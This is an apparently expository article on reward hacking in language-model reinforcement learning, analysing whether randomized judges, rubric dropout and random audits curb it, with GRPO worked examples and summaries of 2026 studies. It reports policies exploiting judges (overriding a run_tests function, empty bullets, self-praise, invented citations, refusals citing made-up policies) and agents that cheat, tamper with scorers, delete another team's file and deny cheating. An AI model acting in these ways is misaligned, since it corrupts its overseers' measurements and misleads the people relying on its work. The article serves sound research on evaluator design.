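# Fixed and randomized evaluators: does unpredictability reduce reward hacking?

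## Background: evaluators, rewards and three ways to randomize them

A large language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers. In a late stage of training, called reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, an evaluator scores each one, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The evaluator can be a program that runs tests, a person or another language model. All evaluators make mistakes, and a model trained for a long time against the same evaluator tends to produce answers that score well because of those mistakes. One proposed remedy, long used in tax offices and traffic policing, is to leave part of the checking to chance.

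### From scores to updates

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The training program samples responses, collects their scores and uses them to adjust the probabilities.

A score alone is little help in deciding which way to adjust the policy. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this stage of training, points out that a reward of 0.7 could be excellent on a hard question or poor on an easy one. Older methods trained a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

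One step goes like this. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, often 8 or 16 of them. The evaluator gives each a reward. The program then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) more likely if its response has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. The update usually stops changing a token's probability once it has moved about 20 percent from its old value, and many runs also penalize drifting away from the starting model. When the evaluator scores only the finished response, all the response's tokens share one advantage, so a positive advantage makes both a sound argument and an empty flourish in the same answer more likely.

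In Verma's example, the policy answers a math question four times and gets two right, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives +0.5 for each correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1 and −1. The table shows this group alongside three others.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
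|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.7025 | 0.00433 | +0.0075, −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(Some programs use the sample version of the standard deviation, which is slightly larger and turns the ±1 of the top row into ±0.87. Nothing below hangs on it.)

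If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no learning signal, with or without the division. A group's only success is reinforced more strongly than each success would be in a group with two, and the division increases the difference. On a hard question, where honest attempts mostly fail, that one success may well be an answer that fooled the evaluator. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) identifies this as the situation in which exploitation takes hold.

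In the group of near-identical scores, the best response leads by only a hundredth of a point, but after division by the group's standard deviation it gets exactly the same push as a right answer among three wrong ones. If that hundredth came from random noise in the scoring, the noise moves the policy as far as a real success would. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant without the division, named Dr. GRPO, on the ground that dividing gives extra weight to questions whose rewards barely vary because they are too easy or too hard. Both forms are in use, and the choice between them affects how much harm noisy scores can do.

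GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so only differences within a group affect training. An evaluator that scores every response one point too low therefore does no harm. Errors matter when they raise one response above the others in its group for a bad reason.

### Judges, rubrics and reward hacking

Medical advice and essays have no answer key, so developers commonly use a language model, called a judge, to score them. They often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response satisfies, divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for naming the main interaction and 2 for being well organized. A response that gives the correct dose and is well organized but omits the interaction earns 7 of 10 points, for a reward of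 0.7.

Criteria like "well-organized" recur across thousands of prompts, so a policy can exploit them with the same trick each time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion whatever the content. In the drug example, if four responses all get the dose wrong and omit the interaction, but one has bullets, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO with division then gives the bulleted answer an advantage of +1.73. The policy doesn't need a plan to cheat, because once sampling produces a bulleted answer, the update makes bullets more common.

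The proxy reward is the score used in training. Researchers check some outputs with a better and more expensive score, the gold reward, to find errors in the proxy. Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, at twenty times the price, as the gold judge on a separate set of prompts every 20 training steps. The gold judge can also be wrong, so they focus less on the size of the gap between the two scores than on whether the scores diverge during training. A constant bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but could not make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises.

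Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put it in a formula that will be useful further on:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

By their definition, hacking occurs when the bias term grows on average over training while true quality stays the same or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses a narrower definition that requires true quality to fall. The wider definition seems better for judging evaluators, because an evaluator that gives points for empty bullets has a fault even if the text under the bullets is as good as before.

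*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cruder hack in a coding environment where the cheap check runs a function named run_tests. A response can define its own function with that name, which the grader then runs instead. Running the problem's real test suite reveals the hack. Strong checks like this usually exist but cost too much to run on every response, so a developer who wants to use them must choose which responses to check. An audit applies such a check to only some of the outputs, usually with a penalty for what it catches.

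### Where chance can enter

A fixed evaluator applies the same scoring rule at every training step. A randomized evaluator selects part of the rule at random, which can be the criteria, the judge or whether to audit.

*Rubric Dropout* randomizes the criteria by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the score at each training step. When "well-organized" is dropped from the drug rubric, 8 points remain, and using bullets earns none of them. All responses in a group must be scored on the same criteria, or one could beat another merely by getting easier ones. The judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway, so dropping criteria requires no extra calls.

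Randomizing the judge can mean picking a model at random from a panel or giving one model randomly chosen instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training language models that use tools, includes the second method. It picks a judge prompt at random for each call so that a policy cannot fit itself to one wording. The toolkit uses its judge mainly for evaluation reports, since calling it for every training response would be slow. Neither method changes the number of judge calls, but a panel takes more work to run than a single model.

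Randomizing which responses are audited differs from the other two methods because each audit costs money. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) borrows this design from economic models of tax evasion. Each response is audited with probability *p* and keeps its proxy reward if no audit occurs. An audited response instead receives the gold reward, minus a fine for each point by which the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward beyond a set tolerance.

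Suppose the proxy gives a hack 2.0 when it deserves 0.5, and gives an honest response the 1.2 it deserves. The proxy overstates the hack's reward by 1.5, so with a tolerance of 0.5, the fine applies to 1 point. If one response in five is audited and the fine is 1 per point, an audited hack gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The hack's average reward is then 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.5, which is still more than the honest response gets. Raising the fine to 5 per point lowers the hack's average to 0.7, which is less than the honest response gets.

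The expected fine, which is the probability of an audit times the fine, went from 0.2 to 1.0. Auditing half of all responses with a fine of 2 also gives an expected fine of 1.0, but the hack's average reward is then only 0.25, because each audit removes the unearned part of the proxy reward before any fine is applied, and more frequent audits remove it more often.

### Random, secret, changing, noisy

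Discussions of unpredictable evaluation tend to blur four properties, and an evaluator can have any one of them without the others.

Secrecy and randomness are separate properties of an evaluator. Lyu and colleagues track their policy's real accuracy with a program that compares the last boxed answer with a reference solution. The policy never sees this checker and gets no reward from it, but the checker is deterministic, so the same answer always gets the same verdict. A publicly announced plan to audit one response in five at random hides only the outcome of the next draw. A hidden rule is also hard to keep secret once it determines rewards, because every score reveals some information about it.

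An evaluator can change without being randomized. In one version of its method, *DeepSeekMath* repeatedly retrains the reward model, a network that serves as evaluator, on the policy's latest outputs mixed with 10 percent of older data. Rotating judges in a fixed order also changes the evaluator, and does so predictably. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict rotation of five judges with a random draw from the same five on a benchmark of two-turn conversations. With five judge calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's top choice in 33 percent of trials with the random draw and 20 percent with the rotation.

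The lottery is therefore the worse choice for plain measurement. However, the models in that experiment were not adapting to the judges, and the argument for a lottery depends on policies that do. Even with such policies, a lottery is not necessarily better than a rota, because a policy that cannot tell which judge the rota has reached is in much the same position as one that faces a random draw.

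Noise is the property easiest to mistake for randomization. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 29 comparisons 50 times each on two judges and found that, on average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that comparison. Some of this inconsistency may come from the order of the two answers, which varied between trials. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

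So a judge at ordinary settings already produces unpredictable scores. The formula above suggests that this noise can't replace a randomized evaluator, because asking the same judge again redraws the noise but doesn't change the bias. Measurements in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) are consistent with this. The typical spread of a judge's repeated scores for one item rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature one, while the correlation between its average scores and the true ranking stayed at about 0.88.

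Yang, Hou and Yang (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, 2026) polled the same judge several times at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority vote. For the smallest judge, accuracy on a deliberately tricky benchmark rose from 46.3 percent with one vote to 48.2 percent with five. Across the judges in that model family, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was at least 0.944, where 1 would mean identical mistakes every time.

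Training a policy in effect averages the judge's scores over many responses. One run by Lyu and colleagues scores 76,800. Suppose a judge overrates bulleted answers by 0.2 points and its scores vary randomly by one point from call to call. The noise mostly hides the bias in any single comparison, but an average over that many responses is accurate to better than a hundredth of a point, which is enough to reveal it. The noise slows the policy's drift toward bullets without changing its direction.

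A randomized evaluator differs from a merely noisy one because drawing a different judge or different criteria can change the bias term itself. This works only to the extent that the judges or criteria differ. Zhu and colleagues stress that an error shared by the whole panel remains however judges are assigned. If all five judges overrate bullet points, for example, choosing among them at random won't help.

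A fair test of randomization has to give the fixed and randomized evaluators the same number of judge calls or gold checks and compare the results by gold reward. It also has to account for the noise that randomization adds, since scores that vary for reasons unrelated to the response make each update less reliable. The training experiments of 2025 and 2026 bear on whether the reduction in reward hacking is worth that noise, as does much older research on inspectors, taxpayers and police.

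## How policies exploit a judge that stays the same

One training step changes a policy very little, so a single undeserved reward does almost no harm, but the harm adds up when a judge keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts the bare words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 60 percent of math problems, and the policy happens to write nothing else in 2 percent of its responses. With 256 responses per step, about five consist of that phrase, and the judge rewards three of them. Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, so these three score well above their groups' averages, and the update makes the phrase slightly more common. At the next step, the judge makes the same mistake and rewards a few more responses. Once the phrase makes up 10 percent of responses, it receives about 15 rewards per step, all pushing the policy in the same direction as the original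 three. If the judge's errors were random instead, they would roughly cancel over that many steps.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set out the standard version of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They studied reward models, networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. A gold model stood in for people, both labeling the data used to train the proxy models and scoring the policies. As a policy trained against a proxy, its proxy reward kept rising, but its gold reward rose and then fell. Experiments from 2026 use language models as judges and examine in more detail which of the judge's errors a policy finds, how soon it finds them, and how much harm they do.

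### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu and colleagues tested whether one can tell in advance which of them will matter. They took 14 kinds of worthless answer, among them gibberish, a lone "{" and "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted such a string as correct (its false-positive rate) and how often the starting policy produced it. Multiplying the two gives the exposure score, which they also express per training step:

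exposure per step = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × false-positive rate

This is the number of undeserved rewards a pattern should receive at each step early in training. In the example above, it is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1.

Lyu and colleagues' small policy almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families, and the control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the strings in a short round of preliminary training, each in 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated the rates between runs so that the strings a judge accepted most often were not always the ones the policy produced most often. They then trained the policy with GRPO, using the judge as the only source of reward.

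Exploitation became established in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern whose use rose sharply was the one with the highest exposure. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. A predictor's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen exploited pattern higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor measured before training | First exploited pattern named correctly (of 12 runs) | AUROC (24 runs with four core judges) |
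|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | cannot name one | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone did nearly as well at separating exploited patterns from the rest, but it predicted which would be exploited first only half the time. Ordinary accuracy was misleading, because the more accurate judges tended to be the ones exploited. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and graded normal answers more accurately, at 97.9 percent against 93.3 percent. But it accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, against 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

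Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the time before it took off. Patterns received between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards before taking off. In the main runs, no pattern that received fewer than 1.92 rewards per step took off. That threshold probably depends on the length of the run, because a pattern rewarded less often needs more steps to reach the same total.

Whether a policy exploited the judge depended as much on the difficulty of the problems as on the judge. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the policy. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. GRPO reinforces an accepted response most when it is the only one in its group. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted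 response if it accepts six.

Blocking a known loophole didn't stop the policy from exploiting the judge. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one string, as a developer might after spotting it, and each time the policy exploited a different string. In three of the four runs, it was the string that exposure had predicted.

A policy can also move on to a better loophole even if no one patches the current one. A pattern spreads only while the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. When one pattern fills most of the group, that average approaches the pattern's own acceptance rate, so only patterns the judge accepts even more often can still spread. Lyu and colleagues ran four tests with two planted strings in which the string with the lower false-positive rate spread first. In three of them, the other string had replaced it by step 300. In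 the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the other string, so it could not switch.

Policies do not always exploit a fixed judge. One judge in the study accepted each tested string on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and no policy exploited it.

### Flaws that come mixed with good work

A lone "{" is obviously not a solution, but in open-ended tasks judges often have a weakness for features that good answers also contain, such as a tidy layout. Wang, Hao and colleagues studied this by planting the weakness themselves. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature (particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set layout). They trained a four-billion-parameter policy on the sum and tracked the two parts separately to see when the bonus began to drive the score.

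The researchers tested the four features on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the set layout in medical answers, and the researchers suspect that the policy produced these too rarely to learn from the bonus.

In the other six runs, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the spread, Wang, Hao and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and calculated the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. In instruction following, the favored words had an odds ratio of 1.09, and hacking began at step 116. For the set layout the figures were 0.86 and step 301, and for self-praise 0.53 and step 478. Hacking also began earlier in the medical runs with higher ratios.

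Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation fits how GRPO works. The update reinforces everything in a good answer, including the feature the judge overrates. The policy then produces that feature often enough for the judge's bonus to drive further learning. This is a problem for rubric designers, because the features most worth rewarding are also the ones a policy learns to exploit soonest when the judge overrates them.

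The hacking also left policies less capable than clean training did. Training with the clean judge raised the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below where it started. The other two hacked medical runs ended at 43.2 and 44.4, losing most of the benefit of training. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, did not always reflect this damage. The policy that had learned self-praise in the instruction-following task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, against 8.5 for the policy from the clean run. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's own judge may share some of the planted biases.

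### Errors that judges make unprompted

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed while training a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with prompt-specific rubrics. Some runs used GPT-4o mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results but was not used in training.

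Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and asked how many of them the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Counting only new credits isolates what the policy is learning at that moment. The measure is also conservative because it requires all three panel judges to reject a criterion.

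With the weak judge, the share of the policy's new credit that was undeserved rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed a similar path on the medical questions. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training score was at or near its highest at the end of every run, so watching it would not have exposed the problem.

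Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by type of mistake. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit although the response met only some of them. With the drug rubric used earlier, an example would be crediting "states the dose and the daily maximum" to an answer that gives only the dose. In 35 percent, the judge credited something that the response implied but never said, and in 29 percent it accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific claim.

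The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This limits how much randomizing between judges can help, because it can't remove leniency that they share. The two judges may still err on different responses, so choosing between them at random could help where they differ.

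### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

Different judges can have different faults. Wang, Du and colleagues compared a reward model built on Qwen with one built on Llama. They trained both on the same preference data and matched their accuracy at 79.8 percent. In the runs without audits, they trained a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy against each reward model for 600 steps. Two larger reward models supplied the gold reward.

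They measured how much of the improvement was real with what they call the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward)

If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40 percent of the proxy gain has no matching gain in gold reward. Across the four combinations, the index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. In one run of the Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 by step 600. The early proxy gains were mostly real, but almost none of the gains after the gold reward leveled off were.

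To find out what the policies had learned, the researchers asked them ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws and towns. The honest answer to the second kind is that the policy can't verify the item.

| Policy | Reward model in training | Proxy gain without gold backing | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
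|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (starting point) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | none (starting point) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The policies already made up a great deal before this training. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident specifics, and policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy rewarded displays of diligence, and policies trained against it began explaining how to look up the answer. They invented less but became nearly useless for plain questions. The Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy answered 2 percent of them correctly, down from 35 percent.

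Similarly, formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unbacked gain when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but no more than 4 percent under the Llama proxy. Accuracy scores would not have distinguished these two evaluators, yet each led to a different kind of bad answer. Choosing a judge at random works only if the judges disagree in this way.

By contrast, the policy's habit of agreeing with a user's mistake persisted but did not grow during training. Neither proxy penalized it, and answers that gave in to a wrong suggestion got much more proxy reward than their gold reward justified. But these answers scored about the same as those that stood firm, so they gained no advantage within a group. An evaluator's blind spots are therefore less dangerous in training than its positive preferences, at least while honest answers score as well as dishonest ones.

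Gold reward in these runs mostly leveled off instead of collapsing as it did for Gao and colleagues. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and gold reward fell somewhat more in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. A fixed judge combined with such a penalty may waste training effort more than it ruins the policy, but users can still get invented citations or no answer at all.

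### Better judges and better-hidden hacks

Using a stronger judge is an alternative to randomizing a weak one, and it helped a lot in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed at 15 to 21 percent on medical questions and 19 to 28 percent on science, with no upward trend. The HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

A stronger judge applies the rubric more faithfully, but the rubric can still leave things out. Strong judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A criterion that rewards an answer for mentioning something gives the policy no reason to leave anything out. Mahmoud and colleagues offer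 only correlational evidence that such criteria caused the decline. If they did, drawing judges at random from a pool would not have helped, since every judge would have applied the same incomplete rubric.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested another way to strengthen a judge, by letting it reason in writing before it gives a score. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while the others reasoned first and were also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. After training, both kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed set of answers.

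When policies were trained against judges that didn't reason, the training reward climbed while the gold reward eventually fell, as Gao and colleagues had described. Giving these judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't fix the problem. But policies trained against reasoning judges earned very high scores from the gold judge, on both training prompts and new ones.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse a request by citing a usage policy it had made up to fit that request, and then to end with an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge rated these answers highly, even though the researchers had added a rule against adversarial answers to its instructions. GPT-4.1, the judge for a newer version of Arena-Hard, also rated them highly. In that benchmark's creative writing section, the trained policy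 beat the baseline model about 90 percent of the time and ranked above several frontier models.

GPT-4.1 had no part in training, so the policy had found a weakness that judges from different model families share. The reasoning judges sampled their reasoning at a temperature of 0.7, and this randomness didn't prevent the exploit. A higher gold reward may mean that the policy has learned to exploit the gold judge too, so any comparison of fixed and randomized evaluators also requires someone to read the answers.

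### How common visible hacking is now

Most of the policies in these experiments are small and were trained under conditions that encourage hacking. Recent reports on finished products are more encouraging. In early December, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures behind that month's coverage come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan.

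For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Two of Google's November models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but this imprecision can't explain a gap between 1 and 60 percent.

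Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Slightly older models did worse on a different test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic handled cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A Chinese account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), puts the share of attempts with cheating between 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Common methods included looking up solutions online and attacking systems outside the task. Because the tasks differ, Gray Swan's lower rates don't show that cheating is declining.

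All these figures cover only rule-breaking that a tester can recognize. Padding an answer to satisfy a completeness criterion breaks no rule, and neither does inventing a usage policy in a creative writing test. Even open cheating can leave little trace in a model's written reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the researcher Thaman that only 72 percent of hacking episodes came with an explicit written rationale.

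The rates also depend on what agents know about the check. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing a teammate do so. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated.

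## Why a random judge can act like an average judge

A developer who has three judges, each with its own faults, might draw one at random at every training step. A policy that maximizes its expected reward under this scheme has the same goal as one scored by the average of the three judges. Uncertainty about which judge will be drawn therefore doesn't by itself discourage hacking, even though the policy can never count on a particular fault being rewarded.

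### The lottery and the average

Suppose the policy writes a response, and the program then draws one of J judges with equal probability and uses that judge's score as the reward. The response's expected reward is

expected reward = (score from judge 1 + … + score from judge J) ÷ J

which is simply its average score. The policy writes before the draw, so it can't tailor the answer to the judge. It can only make responses with high average scores more likely, which is what it would do if every judge scored every response. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model doesn't depend on the judge, so adding it changes nothing.

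The same holds for each update. If the program draws one judge per group of responses and subtracts the group's mean reward, each response's advantage, averaged over draws, equals the advantage the average judge would give it. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for rubrics. Dropping each criterion with probability *f* multiplies every response's expected advantage by 1 − *f*, so on average the policy moves in the same direction as under the full rubric.

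People often turn down a gamble even when its average payoff is good, so choosing inspectors at random may deter them from cheating. The training objective depends only on the mean reward, so it doesn't penalize risk.

For example, an honest answer might score 0.7 with each of three judges. Hack A exploits a fault that only judge 1 has, and hack B exploits a fault that all three have.

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
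|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hack A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hack B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A policy trained against judge 1 alone learns hack A, which beats the honest answer by 1.0 to 0.7. Under the lottery, hack A averages 0.6, less than the honest answer, because judges 2 and 3 don't have judge 1's fault. Hack B beats the honest answer under any single judge, the lottery or the average. The lottery's benefit therefore comes from using judges whose errors differ.

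If one of J judges overrates a hack by some amount and the others score it correctly, the hack's average score rises by that amount divided by J. The hack outscores the honest answer on average when this rise is larger than the loss in quality. Judge 1 overrates hack A by 0.6, which raises its average by 0.2, but the hack is 0.3 worse than the honest answer, so it still scores lower on average. A hack that barely lowers quality, like adding unnecessary bullets, is much harder to discourage this way.

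Scoring every response with all three judges gives the same averages but takes three times as many evaluations. It also removes the noise of drawing one judge at random, where hack A's reward jumps between 1.0 and 0.4. Because of this noise, random drawing needs many draws to act like averaging. A developer who draws one judge to pick the best of 32 finished answers gets that judge's errors in full.

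### How standardized advantages turn the average into a vote

Many training programs also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. This breaks the equivalence, because the standard deviation depends on which judge the program drew. Yang and colleagues note the same caveat for their result on rubrics.

The effect is easiest to see in a group of two responses. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation then gives +1 to the response with the higher reward and −1 to the other, however small the gap. If the rewards are random, a response's expected advantage is the probability that it scores higher minus the probability that it scores lower. I apply this formula below to a randomly chosen judge, which is a derivation and not an experimental result.

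Hack D is nearly as good as the honest answer and scores 1.0, 0.65 and 0.65, for an average of 0.77. In a group with the honest answer, the average judge gives hack D an advantage of +1. If the program instead draws one judge for the group, hack D gets +1 from judge 1 and −1 from each of the others:

expected advantage of hack D = (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = −1/3

The lottery now discourages hack D, which the average judge rewards. Without the division, the three judges would give D advantages of +0.15, −0.025 and −0.025, whose mean of +0.033 is exactly what the average judge gives. The division keeps the sign of each gap but discards its size, so the expected advantage depends on how many judges score each response higher, which in effect makes it a majority vote.

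A majority vote helps when one judge greatly overrates a hack and the others notice a slight defect, but it does harm when only one judge notices a serious fault. Suppose two judges score hack C at 0.75 because they like its layout, while the third gives it 0.1 because the drug dose is dangerous. Hack C wins the vote even though its average is only 0.53. The table shows each hack's advantage over the honest answer.

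| Hack | Average score | Advantage from the average judge | Judge 1 drawn | Judge 2 drawn | Judge 3 drawn | Expected advantage under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| B | 0.90 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 0.53 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1/3 |
| D | 0.77 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |

Whether the vote is an improvement therefore depends on the panel. It works well when one judge is bad and the rest are sound, but it is dangerous when two weak judges can outvote a strong one on the very errors the strong judge was there to catch. This danger is realistic, since the weak judge made many more mistakes than the strong one in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

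In larger groups, the result depends on how similar the other responses are. If hack D appears among seven honest answers that all score 0.7, its advantage is +2.65 with judge 1 and −2.65 with the others, so the majority of judges still determines whether its expected advantage is positive or negative. But suppose a group of four contains hack D, the honest answer and two more honest answers that every judge scores at 0.9 and 0.3. Hack D's expected advantage under the lottery is then +0.38, close to the +0.45 it gets from the average judge. Variation among the honest answers accounts for most of the standard deviation, so dividing by it no longer removes the effect of the size of judge 1's error.

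Vojnovic and Yun show that, for very large groups, the advantage approaches a response's distance from the mean reward, divided by the spread of rewards for that prompt. A lottery then averages the judges' scores after rescaling each judge to the same spread, so a judge that scores everything between 0.70 and 0.71 has as much influence as one that uses the whole scale. If the judges' spreads are similar, the result is close to an ordinary average.

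A developer who wants a random judge to match the average judge can leave out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, as Dr. GRPO does. These calculations also ignore the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, but that limit matters little when updates are small.

### Other ways randomness can matter

The averaging result leaves at least five other ways for randomness to make a difference:

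- A lottery needs only one judge call per response, so the same budget can cover a larger panel.
- A random audit can carry a fine, as in the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, and the fine changes the reward itself.
- The draw adds more noise to some updates than to others, which may slow hacks that depend on a single criterion.
- An agent for whom extra effort on one task becomes steadily more costly may spread its effort when it doesn't know which task will count.
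- The result requires the policy to be ignorant of the draw, since a policy that could recognize judge 1 in advance would use hack A then and answer honestly otherwise, for an average reward of 0.8 instead of 0.7.

### Taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement

Hack D survives averaging because one judge's large error outweighs small deductions by two others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models and compared averaging with two stricter ways to combine the scores. One took the minimum score, and the other subtracted a penalty from the mean when the models disagreed.

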